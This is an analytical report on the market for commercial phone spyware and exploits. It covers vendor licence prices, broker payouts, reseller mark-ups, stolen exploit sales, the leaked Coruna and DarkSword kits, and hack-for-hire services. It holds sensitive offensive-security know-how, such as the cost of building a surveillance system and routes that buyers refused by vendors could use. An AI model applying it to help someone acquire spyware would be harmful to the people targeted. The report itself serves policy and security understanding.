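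The three services targeted 100 people in 2018 alone, more than the bureau's 40 licences could have covered if each was permanently tied to one person. Either the services could move licences from one person to another, as with concurrent slots, or the bureau bought more. If the services shared 40 movable slots and kept them full from 2018 through 2021, they could have watched each of the 563 people targeted in that period for about 104 days.

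Operators also targeted the phones of Brejza's father and assistant. If all three are among the 578, spying on Brejza cost about 173,000 zloty, based on the simple average per target.

### Ghana's 8 million dollars

A criminal trial in Ghana produced separate figures for the vendor and the reseller, which are missing for Poland. Prosecutors told the High Court in Accra that NSO's price for Pegasus was $6 million and that the local reseller, Infralocks, added $2 million, which brought the total to the reported $8 million. The National Communications Authority, Ghana's telecom regulator, provided the money, although the system was meant for the national security services.

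Infralocks' share was a quarter of what Ghana agreed to pay, or a mark-up of a third on NSO's price. Fortuna's figures for Matic give almost the same mark-up, so the margin claimed in Poland is plausible for a reseller, even though the purchase papers don't support the claim. QuaDream's reseller in Cyprus kept only 8% of revenue.

By the prosecution's account, the regulator paid out only $4 million of the $8 million contract sum, and only $1 million of that reached NSO. The trial was largely about what happened to the other $3 million. The $8 million is therefore useful as the price a new customer agreed to pay, but it overstates Ghana's spending by $4 million.

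It is less clear whether the system ever worked. Eight NSO employees travelled to Ghana in 2016 to install it and train local staff, which is evidence that NSO delivered equipment but not that anyone infected a phone. NSO had received only a sixth of its price. Under Intellexa's 2021 offer, the software would become fully operational only after the customer had paid in full. If NSO applied a similar rule, Ghana may have had servers and trained operators but no way to break into phones.

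The average cost per person can't be calculated from the $4 million without a count of the people targeted. Ghana may have paid millions of dollars without operators ever infecting a phone.

### The US immigration agency's contract with Paragon

The CIA and the FBI had already paid NSO by September 2024, when Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $2 million contract with the American subsidiary of Paragon Solutions. Paragon, an NSO competitor founded in Israel, makes spyware called Graphite. The contract covered a complete system, with a licence, hardware, warranty, maintenance and training.

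ICE suspended the work in October 2024 while the government reviewed whether the deal complied with a 2023 executive order restricting federal use of commercial spyware. It lifted the suspension on 30 August 2025.

Paragon's $2 million contract was worth less than a third of NSO's standard European price and slightly less than the $2.2 million in QuaDream's brochure. But the public contract record doesn't show whether Paragon was cheaper per slot, because it omits the number of concurrent slots and the size of any infection allowance. Five slots would have cost $400,000 each, close to NSO's standard rate, while 50 would have cost $40,000 each.

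The average cost per person is just as uncertain, because it depends on how many people ICE targeted and how much it spent in total. The end of the suspension allowed the work to continue, but neither number can be inferred from it. Even the cost of a month's access is hard to calculate, because it depends on whether Paragon extended the licence to make up for the long interruption.

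## What brokers pay for a working attack

Spyware contracts rarely show what the attack code alone costs. Brokers are a better source, because a few of them publish the most they will pay a researcher for a full exploit chain. These are the highest public offers:

| Date | Broker | iPhone chain | Android chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Zerodium | $1 million | $100,000 |
| 2019 | Zerodium | $2 million | $2.5 million |
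| 2019 | Crowdfense | $3 million | $3 million |
| 2023 | Operation Zero | $20 million | $20 million |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | $7 million | $5 million |
| 2025 | Advanced Security Solutions | $15 million | $15 million |

### Ten years of public offers

Zerodium was among the first brokers to publish a price list. *New zero-day startup offers $20 million* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2025) mentions its $1 million offer of 2015, which seems to have been a temporary promotion. The standing offer was $500,000 until September 2016, when Zerodium raised it to $1.5 million (Reisinger, 2016, *How to Make $1.5 Million Hacking the iPhone and iPad*). In January 2019 the company offered $2 million for a zero-click iPhone chain and $1.5 million for a one-click chain (SecurityWeek, *Zerodium Offers $2 Million for iOS Hacks*). Later that year it began offering more for Android than for iPhones, according to *Confirmed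 Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a compilation of public prices.

Crowdfense, a broker based in Dubai, more than doubled its iPhone offer between 2019 and 2024. 9to5Mac reported its range for iPhones as $5 million to $7 million. Crowdfense offered up to $3.5 million, half the top price for a full chain, for an attack that runs code on an iPhone and escapes the sandbox but doesn't take full control of the phone. It also offered up to $9 million for a zero-click chain that arrives by text message, according to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*.

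Operation Zero, a Russian broker, raised its top offer from $200,000 to $20 million in September 2023. It said the end user was "a non-NATO country", according to SecurityWeek's *Russian Zero-Day Acquisition Firm Offers $20 Million for Android, iOS Exploits*. Advanced Security Solutions, a company in the United Arab Emirates, launched in August 2025 with an offer of $20 million for a way to break into any smartphone with a text message, and $15 million for one that worked only on iPhones or only on Android.

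The table makes prices seem to rise faster than they probably did, because it compares brokers with different customers and different reasons to advertise. Crowdfense's own offer for an iPhone attack rose by about 18% a year between 2019 and 2024.

No 2026 price list seems to be public. An undated article by ForkLog gives Crowdfense's current offers as $7 million for iPhones and $5 million for Android, the same as in 2024. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* reports that Operation Zero cut its $20 million offer to $2.5 million in August 2025, but the article it cites, by Franceschi-Bicchierai, doesn't mention a cut. A companion essay, *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026), describes the $20 million offer as lasting through 2025.

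### Why an offer is not a price

A broker's offer is the most it might pay. Crowdfense's payouts start at $10,000, and it considers only exploits that are fully functional and previously unreported. It also wants exclusivity, so a researcher who sells to Crowdfense cannot sell the same code to anyone else.

Few completed sales are public, and most of those are old. Hacking Team, an Italian vendor whose internal files leaked in 2015, bought exclusive rights to one exploit for $80,500 and another for $95,000. The asking prices were $100,000 and $150,000. The company paid $39,000 to $45,000 each for three exploits that the seller could also sell to others. The exploits attacked different programs, so exclusivity may explain only part of the price difference.

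Buyers can disagree widely about what an exploit is worth. In 2007 the researcher Charlie Miller reported that one US government agency had offered $10,000 for a Linux exploit, while another had offered $80,000 if it worked on a particular version. Miller eventually sold it to the second agency for $50,000, without that condition.

*Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* puts actual payments at 30% to 70% of brokers' advertised maximums. At that rate, Crowdfense would pay between $2.1 million and $4.9 million for an iPhone chain it advertises at $7 million. The compilation also includes Operation Zero's payment of $1.3 million for eight stolen exploits, or about $162,500 each. That payment is a poor test of the range because Operation Zero's $20 million offer was for a full chain rather than a single exploit.

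Large offers are also advertising. A new broker needs researchers to know that it exists, and an offer of $20 million gets it into the news. Advanced Security Solutions had just launched and did not disclose its owners or customers. It offered twice as much as Crowdfense for an iPhone chain but only $2 million for a WhatsApp exploit, for which Crowdfense offered up to $8 million. If both lists reflected actual sale prices, they should not have differed so much in opposite directions.

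But the lists probably have some basis in real prices. A researcher with experience of the market told Franceschi-Bicchierai that such prices are normally "in the ball park". They can even be too low. Operation Zero's chief executive, Sergey Zelenyuk, said in 2023 that Zerodium and Crowdfense had not updated their lists and were probably paying more than they advertised. He had an interest in making $20 million look reasonable, but Crowdfense did raise its public offers the following year.

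### Apple's competing offer

Researchers can also sell to the company whose software they have broken. Apple's top reward has been $2 million since October 2025, and bonuses can raise the total to more than $5 million, according to the company's announcement, quoted in *Apple’s Bug Bounty Program* (Schneier, 2025). The bonuses are for flaws in test versions of its software and for defeating Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that turns off some features to protect people at high risk of attack.

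Crowdfense's maximum of $7 million is three and a half times Apple's basic reward of $2 million. The gap may be much smaller in practice, because a researcher would get only $2.1 million if Crowdfense paid 30% of its maximum. Apple also introduced a faster process that pays some researchers once it has verified the flaw, even before it releases a fix, whereas a broker may spread its payments over months.

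Apple's reward probably sets a rough minimum for what brokers must pay. A researcher who could legally get $2 million from Apple has little reason to accept much less from a broker, unless the exploit chain doesn't meet Apple's conditions. Apple buys a flaw to repair it, which makes the exploit useless, so a broker's customers need Apple not to find out about the flaws they use.

### What middlemen add

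The customer usually pays more than the researcher receives. People who had worked in the trade told the Atlantic Council that each broker in a chain of sales adds 10% to 15%. In 2019, Maor Shwartz, who founded an exploit brokerage, put the commission at 15% on sales to governments and 17% on sales to companies.

Reselling an attack three times, with a mark-up of 10% to 15% each time, would raise its price by 33% to 52%. If a researcher received $7 million for an iPhone exploit chain, the final customer would pay between $9.3 million and $10.6 million. It is unclear whether brokers' public price lists already include these mark-ups.

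Some mark-ups are far larger. A former official at the US Office of the National Cyber Director told DeSombre Bernsen that a researcher who didn't know the market might sell a good bug for $100,000, and that a customer might pay $750,000 to $1 million for it. Ordinary commissions can't explain this, because at 15% per sale it would take 15 sales to raise the price from $100,000 to $750,000. More likely, someone along the way knew what the bug was worth and kept most of the difference. Some of the money may also have paid for turning the bug into a reliable exploit.

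Researchers accept these terms partly because government buyers are secretive and hard to find. DeSombre Bernsen found that a seller usually needs an existing contract or a personal contact to reach them. Foreign researchers often have neither. The government may not know who found the flaw or whether a middleman has also sold it to another government. If another buyer is caught using the exploit, it may stop working for everyone.

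### Why a chain costs millions

Developing an exploit now takes six to eighteen months, up from days or weeks in the early 2000s. If each exploit took one engineer that long, a chain of three or four would take that engineer one and a half to six years.

NSO's total spending in 2025 was about $330,000 per employee. At that rate, the labour to build an exploit chain would cost roughly $500,000 to $2 million, well below the $5 million to $7 million that Crowdfense offered for an iPhone chain.

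The calculation leaves out failed attempts, which can be expensive. A researcher may spend months on a flaw that turns out to be useless, or the phone maker may fix it before anyone buys it. Two researchers can also find the same flaw independently, and either may sell or report it first. Companies that depend on one or two sales a year need each sale to cover the months without income.

Skilled people are scarce too. Security experts told DeSombre Bernsen that thousands of people worldwide could probably find zero-days and write exploits for them, but at most a few hundred could be trained to do it well. Several companies said engineers fresh out of university needed at least another year of training before they could produce anything saleable.

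### Who pays when a flaw is repaired

A government that buys an exploit outright can pay in instalments to limit its loss if the flaw is fixed. Hacking Team agreed to buy one exploit for $45,000, paying half first and the rest in two equal monthly instalments. If the contract had allowed it to stop paying once the flaw was fixed, a fix in the first month would have cost the seller $22,500. Shwartz described longer schedules, with a first payment after about two weeks of testing and the rest over three to six months.

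Government customers may want proof that an exploit works reliably and leaves no traces, but the phone maker could fix the flaw during testing. Longer tests also leave the customer less time to use the exploit.

Some companies instead charge a flat annual fee for access to everything they find. In 2011 the American company Endgame offered 25 zero-days a year for $2.5 million, or $100,000 each. Subscribers lose less when one exploit fails, but they can't be sure that the next one will work on the phone they want to break into. Endgame's annual fee was half the low end of Crowdfense's 2024 range for one iPhone chain.

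Even a chain that no patch has broken needs regular maintenance. Mark Dowd, a co-founder of the exploit developer Azimuth Security, has argued that engineers must check after every software update whether the exploit still works, and that people badly underestimate the cost of this work. Ellis gives the hypothetical example of a $7 million chain that needs $200,000 of maintenance a month, or $2.4 million a year.

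A lawsuit filed in July 2026 shows how much a seller depends on a flaw staying secret. *Уязвимость в iPhone нашли не для того, чтобы закрыть* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Magnet Forensics, which sells tools for getting data out of phones seized by police, sued a former contractor and the Spanish company Paradigm Shift, accusing them of stealing its research on a flaw in two older iPhone chips. Paradigm Shift had described the flaw on its website. Magnet complained that this had drawn Apple's attention to the flaw, and that a repair would sharply reduce the value of its tool.

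### The cost of building a system

A state could buy an exploit chain and build everything else itself. The budget below is for a state that does this to get zero-click access to iPhones. It uses Crowdfense's 2024 price range for the chain, $5 million to $7 million, and adds one broker's mark-up of 10% to 15%. It assumes staff cost $330,000 each, as at NSO, with ten people in the low estimate and twenty in the high one. The team sizes and the cost of servers and test phones are guesses.

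| First-year cost | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit chain | $5.5 million | $8.05 million |
| Replacement after a repair | none | $8.05 million |
| Staff | $3.3 million | $6.6 million |
| Servers and test phones | $500,000 | $1 million |
| Total | $9.3 million | $23.7 million |

NSO's European customers paid an estimated $8 million to $8.5 million for 15 slots with covert vectors between 2018 and 2020. Building a system would cost slightly more than that by the low estimate and almost three times as much by the high one. The comparison is imperfect because exploit prices have risen since 2020, and NSO's licence prices may have risen too.

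The largest uncertainty is the price of the chain. If the researcher accepted $2 million, the same as Apple's basic reward, and the broker added 10%, the low estimate would fall to $6 million. Building would then be cheaper than buying NSO's system, if the chain worked all year. To attack Android phones as well, the state would need a second chain, which would add about $5.5 million at Crowdfense's maximum price.

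A licence usually costs less because customers share the cost of the chain. If ten customers split $8 million, each pays $800,000. A state that builds its own system pays the full amount, and pays it again when the chain breaks. Intellexa would have charged its 2021 customer €3.4 million (about $4 million) to maintain the basic system in the second year. The self-built system would cost $3.3 million in salaries that year under the low estimate, plus $5.5 million for each new chain.

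Building a system also takes longer than buying one. Intellexa promised delivery within 90 days, while a state starting from nothing would first have to hire a team, write an implant and test it. But the state's own system would have no vendor limits on how many phones it could infect, how many it could monitor at once, or in which countries, and no vendor's staff could look inside it. These advantages matter most to a state that has many targets, or targets that a vendor would refuse to let it attack.

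### Has AI made phone exploits cheaper?

AI systems have made it cheaper to find software flaws, but no public price from 2026 shows that they have made phone exploit chains cheaper. Ellis, writing in April 2026, describes an AI tool that reproduced about half of a set of publicly known flaws for $2.77 each. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems found 54 of 63 flaws the organisers had planted and 18 real ones nobody had known about.

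Finding a flaw is only part of the work. Ellis argues that the rest has become more expensive, because a modern exploit chain needs five or more components where three were enough five years earlier, and engineers have to keep all of them working. On this view, AI helps experts attacking the best-protected phones more than it helps amateurs, because an expert can quickly discard a plausible but wrong suggestion that an amateur might spend weeks on.

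The high offers from Crowdfense and Operation Zero, which Ellis cites as evidence that top prices are still rising, date from 2023 to 2025, so they can't show how the AI systems of 2026 affected prices. An older case suggests that a larger supply can lower prices. Zerodium once cut its offer for one-click iPhone chains from $1.5 million to $1 million because researchers were selling it too many of them. If AI systems produced a similar surplus, prices could fall again, probably for one-click chains first.

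Some iPhone attacks have become cheaper for reasons unrelated to AI. *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the security company iVerify found criminals using leaked exploit kits to infect ordinary people's iPhones on a large scale. Two kits, Coruna and DarkSword, accounted for about 75% of the infections iVerify detected. It found fewer infections on company phones, which it attributed partly to employers forcing staff to install updates. A government whose target neglects updates may not need a $7 million exploit chain.

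### Do exploits now expire sooner?

AI also helps phone makers find flaws before attackers can use them. Google's AI system Big Sleep found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that Google believed attackers were preparing to exploit. Ellis calls this the first public case of an AI system stopping an exploit before anyone used it. Dowd expects large technology companies to benefit especially, because they have more computing power than the attackers and can now rewrite code in much less time than the two years it would once have taken.

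Discovering a flaw doesn't protect anyone until the repair reaches their phone. Ellis reports that a repair typically arrives about 15 days after an attack becomes public, and that AI has barely shortened the time needed to distribute it. In September 2026 Apple repaired a flaw reported by Meta's security team, which attackers may already have used against selected people, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Apple Patches Zero-Day Linked to 'Extremely Sophisticated Attack'*. Apple repaired older iPhones only in a later update, so the exploit may have kept working on some phones after it stopped working on others. SecurityWeek reported that the later update repaired 286 flaws in Apple's phone and computer software, but the number found by AI is not public.

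The more flaws a chain depends on, the more likely someone else is to discover one of them. Ellis cites two studies from 2017 that estimated how often someone else finds the same flaw within a year. The rate was about 5.7% in a private collection of zero-days and 21.9% among published Android flaws. For a chain that depends on three flaws, the chance that someone finds at least one within a year is 16% at the lower rate and 52% at the higher one, if the discoveries are independent. Ellis expects AI to raise these rates, but nobody has published a recent measurement for the exploits that governments hold.

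Zero-click attacks on iPhones still happen. An attack through iMessage infected a Serbian student activist's phone with Pegasus in December 2025 and January 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Pegasus Zero-Click Spyware Exploit Infects Serbian Student Movement Member's iPhone* (2026). Google counted 90 zero-days in use across all software in 2025, up from 75 in 2024. The increase could mean that attackers had more exploits or had to replace them more often, or that investigators got better at detecting them.

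A fall in price might not save buyers money if attacks also stop working sooner. A $7 million exploit chain that works for a year costs about $583,000 per month of use. If it works for only four months, it costs $1.75 million per month, and the price would have to fall to about $2.3 million to bring the monthly cost back to $583,000.

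## Buyers whom vendors will not serve

A rich private client could afford most of the contracts described so far, but vendors say they would refuse the sale. NSO sells only to government agencies, according to Vice's *NSO Group Employee Allegedly Stole Company’s Powerful Spyware for Personal Profit*. Even governments can be turned away, because Israel has legal control over NSO's exports and refused to allow a sale to Ukraine.

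### How well the rule holds

Private companies already buy spyware, because vendors often sell through resellers. In Mexico, Ghana and Poland, a private firm acted as an intermediary between NSO and the state. In Greece, a private security firm bought Predator, and the government denies ever owning it. If that is true, the firm had a working system and no state customer.

The evidence is better that officials have used a state's system for private ends. In 2021 the High Court in London published its finding that agents of Dubai's ruler, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, or of his state had used Pegasus to hack the phone of his former wife, Princess Haya, during a dispute over custody of their two children. They also hacked the phones of five people around her, including two of her lawyers. The court found that he had given at least implied authority for the hacking. The buyer was a government,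 as NSO's rule required.

A Mexican case suggests that companies can benefit from such attacks too. In 2017 the Citizen Lab reported that someone had sent Pegasus links to three prominent supporters of a tax on sugary drinks. Drinks companies had an obvious interest in these people, while it's hard to see why the police or army would. But the Citizen Lab did not identify the operator, and nobody has shown that a company requested or paid for the attacks.

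A state that already has a phone-hacking system can usually target another phone for almost nothing. A private person with enough influence over that state might therefore get, in exchange for a favour, access that would cost a new customer millions. No public record puts a monetary value on such a favour.

### States that one vendor refuses

Ukraine's experience suggests that a government refused by one vendor can often find another. The country could not buy Pegasus, but Intellexa was willing to sell it Predator.

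Newer vendors give these buyers more choice. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes attacks in Turkey and Malaysia and links them to PARS Defense, a Turkish vendor, and its customers. A state that no vendor will serve can still buy exploits from a broker and build its own system, for an estimated $9.3 million to $23.7 million in the first year. Some of the exploits for sale may be stolen.

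### Pegasus for 50 million dollars

In 2018 Israeli prosecutors charged an NSO employee with stealing the company's software and trying, unsuccessfully, to sell it for $50 million in cryptocurrency. Police had arrested the 38-year-old on 5 June. The charges included theft by an employee, marketing defence material without a permit and attempting to damage property in a way that would harm national security, according to SC Magazine.

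The $50 million is therefore only the asking price of a seller with little experience of the market. It was about seven times what a European government paid for a standard Pegasus system between 2018 and 2020, but low compared with the company's value. Globes' *Fired employee tried to sell Israeli spy software for $50m* put the value of the stolen products at hundreds of millions of dollars, and Kovacs noted reports that Verint Systems was in talks to buy all of NSO for roughly $1 billion.

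A stolen copy would also have lost its value quickly without NSO's research unit, which spent about $52 million in 2023, slightly more than the thief's asking price. A government that wanted to watch hundreds of people for years would have had to do similar research itself. A buyer with one target might not have minded, if the exploits still worked when it used them and its staff could run the system without NSO's help.

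### What a Russian broker paid for stolen exploits

Peter Williams, an Australian manager at Trenchant, stole at least eight exploit components from the company between 2022 and 2025 and sold them to Operation Zero, the Russian broker that had publicly offered up to $20 million for a phone exploit chain. Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris, develops exploits for the United States and its close allies.

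The $1.3 million usually quoted for these sales is what Williams received, not what the broker agreed to pay. His contracts were worth up to $4 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, which makes the average agreed price about $500,000. Court papers described in Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025), an article in a cybersecurity newsletter, give three of the individual prices:

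| Contract | Agreed price |
|---|---|
| First sale, 2022 | about $240,000 |
| December 2023 | $2 million |
| June 2025 | $500,000, in three payments |
| The other five components, if the total was $4 million | about $250,000 each on average |

The broker protected itself by paying in installments, the first once it had checked that the code worked and the rest only if the code kept working. In one contract Williams also agreed to provide at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. For the June 2025 sale he was due $300,000 at first and two later payments of $100,000, the last in September. The FBI confronted him in August, so he probably never collected the full sum.

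The $2 million contract is one of the few completed deals that can be compared with a broker's advertised prices. According to the court papers, the sum was consistent with the offers the broker had published in September 2023, but those ranged from $200,000 to $20 million, so almost any price would have fit. The contract, the largest known, was for a tenth of the advertised maximum, although that maximum was for a full chain.

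Trenchant lost much more than Williams gained. Williams told the FBI that just two of the tools were worth about $35 million to the company, and prosecutors asked the court to order him to repay that amount. In May 2026 the court instead ordered him to pay $10 million on top of an earlier $1.3 million, Zero Day reported. Trenchant could have sold the tools to several allied governments and maintained them for years, whereas Williams sold each one once, to a buyer who could have reported him. He made less from the thefts than from his job, which paid him more than $2.25 million over the same period.

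On 24 February 2026 Judge Loren AliKhan sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison, followed by three years of supervised release. On the same day the US government imposed sanctions on Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk and several associates. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, this was the first use of a 2023 law against the theft of American trade secrets. The sanctions freeze any property that those sanctioned have in the United States and generally bar Americans from doing business with them.

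The list of associates includes Advance Security Solutions, a broker in the United Arab Emirates and Uzbekistan, according to Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*. This appears to be the firm that offered $15 million for an iPhone chain in 2025. The US government says the firm's operator had assisted Zelenyuk, so the two highest public offers for phone exploits may not be independent evidence of prices.

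Sanctions are unlikely to matter much to a buyer outside the United States. Zelenyuk had set up another company in the Emirates, expecting it to do business in Asia and the Middle East. The U.S. Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) describes this as a probable attempt to get around earlier sanctions on Russian bank accounts.

### Who else could have bought them

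American officials say that Operation Zero resold some of the stolen code to at least one unauthorised user, whom they haven't named. Williams recognised code he had written being used by a South Korean broker, and then sold the Russians at least one more tool.

His lawyer argued that Operation Zero had commercial customers as well as government ones. The lawyer had a motive to say this, because it made the sales look less like helping a hostile state. If the claim is true, a broker may be less strict than a vendor about whom it sells to. But those customers could be other brokers or spyware vendors, and nothing in the case shows an individual buying an exploit to use against someone.

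An individual would also struggle to use what Williams sold, because he sold only components. At the average agreed price of $500,000 each, a chain of four would cost $2 million before the broker's mark-up. The buyer would still need to find four components that worked together on the target's phone, and people who could build the rest of the system.

### iPhone attacks at second hand

In March 2026 Google published reports on two sets of iPhone exploits that had spread from spyware vendors' customers to other groups. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) covers a kit of 23 exploits that form five complete chains. The second set, DarkSword, is a single complete chain that uses six flaws.

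| | Coruna | DarkSword |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone software it works on | iOS 13.0 to 17.2.1 | iOS 18.4 to 18.7 |
| First seen by Google | February 2025 | November 2025 |
| Early users | A customer of an unnamed surveillance vendor | A group targeting people in Saudi Arabia; customers of PARS Defense |
| Later users | A suspected Russian espionage group, then criminals operating from China | The same suspected Russian group, then criminals |
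| Known price | None | None |

Google doesn't know how Coruna passed from one user to the next, but thinks its spread points to an active market in "second hand" zero-day exploits. The exploits were no longer zero-days by then. Apple had fixed the newest of the browser flaws in January 2024, more than a year before Google first saw the kit and almost two years before criminals used it on a large scale. A thief can still make money from an exploit that has lost most of its value to a government, because a thief can target anyone and needs only enough people who have not updated their phones.

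Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant developed at least part of Coruna, according to an extract carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Williams was selling Trenchant's code to a Russian broker at about the time a suspected Russian group was using Coruna, so the components he stole may have been in it. Neither Google nor the prosecutors have said that they were. If this were proved, his contracts would give the first known price for any part of the kit.

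DarkSword spread faster. Google saw several unrelated users deploy it within about two months, which suggests that its seller did not promise anyone exclusive use. One group's version handled some iPhone software incorrectly, and Google suspects that part of the code was written months before the group obtained it. If the sales were not exclusive, each buyer probably paid less, as Hacking Team did.

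DarkSword then became free when it leaked on GitHub. CyberScoop's *DarkSword’s GitHub leak threatens to turn elite iPhone hacking into a tool* reported that the leak potentially put hundreds of millions of devices at risk. Apple had fixed every flaw DarkSword used by iOS 26.3, so the people at risk were those who had not installed the updates.

Criminals have since used both kits on a large scale. *MoldyRoost* (Roshan and Stein, 2026) linked more than 480 advertising domains to one operation that ran from May to November 2026 and targeted people in over 47 countries. The operation tried to steal cryptocurrency, passwords, messages and photos. Its files also referred to two newer kits, one meant for phones already protected against DarkSword. The researchers didn't find all the code for these newer kits, so it isn't clear how well they work on a recent iPhone.

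These campaigns are less useful for reaching one particular person than their size suggests. The security company iVerify found about one infection for every 935 checks among users of its consumer service, according to Antipov. That rate is alarming for a mass crime, but the criminals were infecting whoever happened to be vulnerable. A client with a single target needs that person's phone to be running an outdated version of iOS that the tools cover, and neither Coruna nor DarkSword covers iOS 17.3 to 18.3. Apple's Lockdown Mode also stops Coruna.

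A person whose phone is out of date may get no warning. iVerify found that owners of phones infected with Coruna or DarkSword had not received the notifications that Apple sends to people it believes are spyware targets.

### What hackers for hire charge

Most private clients who pay for hacking seem to buy access to an email account, which is much cheaper than breaking into a phone. The best public figure from a court is the more than $4.8 million that clients paid Aviram Azari, an Israeli private investigator, to arrange hacking over nearly five years. In November 2023 a federal court in New York sentenced him to 80 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit that amount. His targets included American climate campaigners and critics of Wirecard, a German payments company that later collapsed in a fraud scandal.

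Azari's clients together paid him about $1 million a year. Over the whole period, they paid him less than one European government paid for a standard Pegasus system. The total covers many projects and includes his own share, so it doesn't give a price per victim.

Two investigations show how large this business is. For *How mercenary hackers sway litigation battles* (2022), Satter and Bing of Reuters obtained records of more than 80,000 emails that Indian hackers had sent to some 13,000 targets over seven years. They found 35 legal cases in which hackers had tried to get documents from one side or the other. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Inside the global hack-for-hire industry* (2022) described an Indian group that had targeted the private email accounts of more than 100 people, some of them for investigators working for British lawyers and their wealthy clients. Dividing Azari's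 income by Reuters' 13,000 targets would not give a meaningful fee per target, because the emails came from several groups working for many clients.

Mirian and colleagues (2019), in *Hack for Hire*, studied the bottom of the market by posing as customers of 27 services that offered to break into email accounts, typically for $100 to $400. Only five attacked the test accounts, and some of the others were frauds. A private client can't easily complain about a hacker who takes the money and disappears, so the advertised fee understates what a successful break-in costs.

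An email account can be worth as much to a client as a phone, especially in a lawsuit, where the client wants the other side's documents. But access to the account does not let the client listen live through the phone's microphone, track its location or read messages from an encrypted app such as Signal. These fees are not evidence that a hacker for hire could have provided any of that from a fully updated phone.

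### Why the missing case proves little

No case in this section shows a private client buying a working attack on one chosen person's up-to-date phone. That is some evidence that such purchases are rare, but the public learned of the NSO and Trenchant thefts only because the thieves were caught, and a successful secret purchase would leave no court record. The cases are better evidence that would-be buyers of stolen exploits needed more than money. They also needed a seller they could trust and staff who could turn code into a working system.

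States can usually overcome both problems, even when one vendor has refused them, because their intelligence services can employ the staff and they can approach another vendor openly. A billionaire would have to build a small criminal organisation, whose employees could later testify against or blackmail their employer. Most private clients would find it easier to look for a government that already has a system and shares their interest in the target.

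## What the prices have in common and where they differ

The dollar figures in brackets below use the average exchange rate for the relevant year. An empty cell means no public source gives the figure.

| Offer or purchase | Year | Entry price | Slots | Infections allowed | Cost per slot | Cost per infection at full use | Surcharge for phones abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSO, ten iPhone users | 2016 | $1.15 million | | | | | |
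| Poland's purchase of Pegasus | 2017 | 33.4 million zloty ($8.8 million) | 40 | | 835,000 zloty ($221,000) | | |
| NSO, standard European price | 2018 to 2020 | $7 million | 15 | | $467,000 | | $1 million to $2 million |
| QuaDream | 2019 | $2.2 million | | 50 a year | | $44,000 | |
| Candiru | 2019 | €16 million ($17.9 million) | 10 | Unlimited | €1.6 million ($1.79 million) | | €1.5 million for one country and 15 more slots |
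| Intellexa | 2021 | €13.6 million ($16.1 million) | 20 | 400 | €680,000 ($804,000) | €34,000 ($40,000) | €3.5 million |
| Intellexa | 2022 | €8 million ($8.4 million) | 10 | 100 | €800,000 ($842,000) | €80,000 ($84,000) | €1.2 million for five countries |

Some entries in the table are less certain than they look. The figure of 40 slots for Poland comes from one anonymous source and depends on the assumption that the bureau could move its licences between phones. Candiru's basic system may have covered only computers. The 2016 row is nearly empty because the published list doesn't show whether a customer could swap one target for another.

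### Expensive to start, cheap to extend

All four vendors asked for more than $1 million before a customer could reach its first phone. Published or leaked prices for extra capacity exist for three of them, and these were far lower. An extra infection from Intellexa in 2021 cost about a quarter of the average under the basic contract. On NSO's 2016 list, an extra target cost between a fourteenth and an eighth as much as each of the first ten. An extra slot from Candiru cost at most a sixteenth of the original price per slot.

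Prices per infection vary less than prices per slot, which differ by a factor of eight. The three per-infection prices in the table range from $40,000 to $84,000, and the Mexican attorney general's 2014 contract falls within that range at $64,000. These four prices could be this close by chance, especially since one includes a reseller's mark-up.

The right to attack phones abroad added 14% to 29% to NSO's standard price. It added 26% to Intellexa's basic price in 2021 and 15% in 2022, although the 2022 surcharge covered only five countries, which both sides had to agree on.

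### Why vendors charge this way

Economists call a fixed fee combined with a charge for use a two-part tariff. It suits a business that spends heavily before its first sale and little on each use afterwards. *While France was considering buying Pegasus, Morocco was spying on its ministers* (Layan, Mansouri and Vénétitay, 2026) describes French investigators' interview with a French police officer who visited NSO's headquarters while working for Europol. He described a room of about 15 square metres holding every type of iPhone and Android phone, on which NSO continuously tested its attacks. The room costs the same however many phones customers infect. The officer also said that NSO could infect a phone in about 20 seconds, given its number.

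Each new customer also adds costs. According to the internal papers that Amnesty International examined, NSO set up separate servers, domains and attack accounts for every government, so that the exposure of one customer would not lead investigators to the others. A government with one target needs this separation as much as a government with hundreds, and the vendor has to recover the expense through the entry price.

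Reusing an exploit is cheap, but every attack gives someone a chance to discover it. When one zero-click attempt failed, the Pegasus dashboard warned the operator that the system had already interacted with the phone and could have left traces. NSO limited how often a customer could attack the same person and imposed waiting times between attempts. Customers could exempt their own test phones from the waiting times.

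Having an exploit chain discovered can be expensive. Amnesty International reported in 2023 that, according to industry sources, a government buying a complete zero-click chain would pay more than twice the $2.5 million then on a major broker's public list. If replacing an exposed chain cost Intellexa $5 million, the €9,000 (about $10,600) it charged for an extra infection would have covered one exposure in every 470 infections. If its one-click chain cost half as much, the same charge would have covered one in 235. Intellexa would have lost money on the extra infections if exposures were more frequent than that, since the €9,000 also had to cover its other costs. These rates are limits based on assumed replacement costs, not estimates of how often exposures happened.

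Vendors can pass part of the risk of a repair on to exploit sellers. According to Gentile and colleagues, some sellers offer exploit chains by subscription and owe the vendor a working replacement if a phone maker repairs a flaw the chain relies on. A vendor with such a subscription mainly loses time. Intellexa needed at most six months to put a new Android chain into its product after a repair in November 2021. But a vendor that has guaranteed access may not get paid while its attack isn't working, according to Google.

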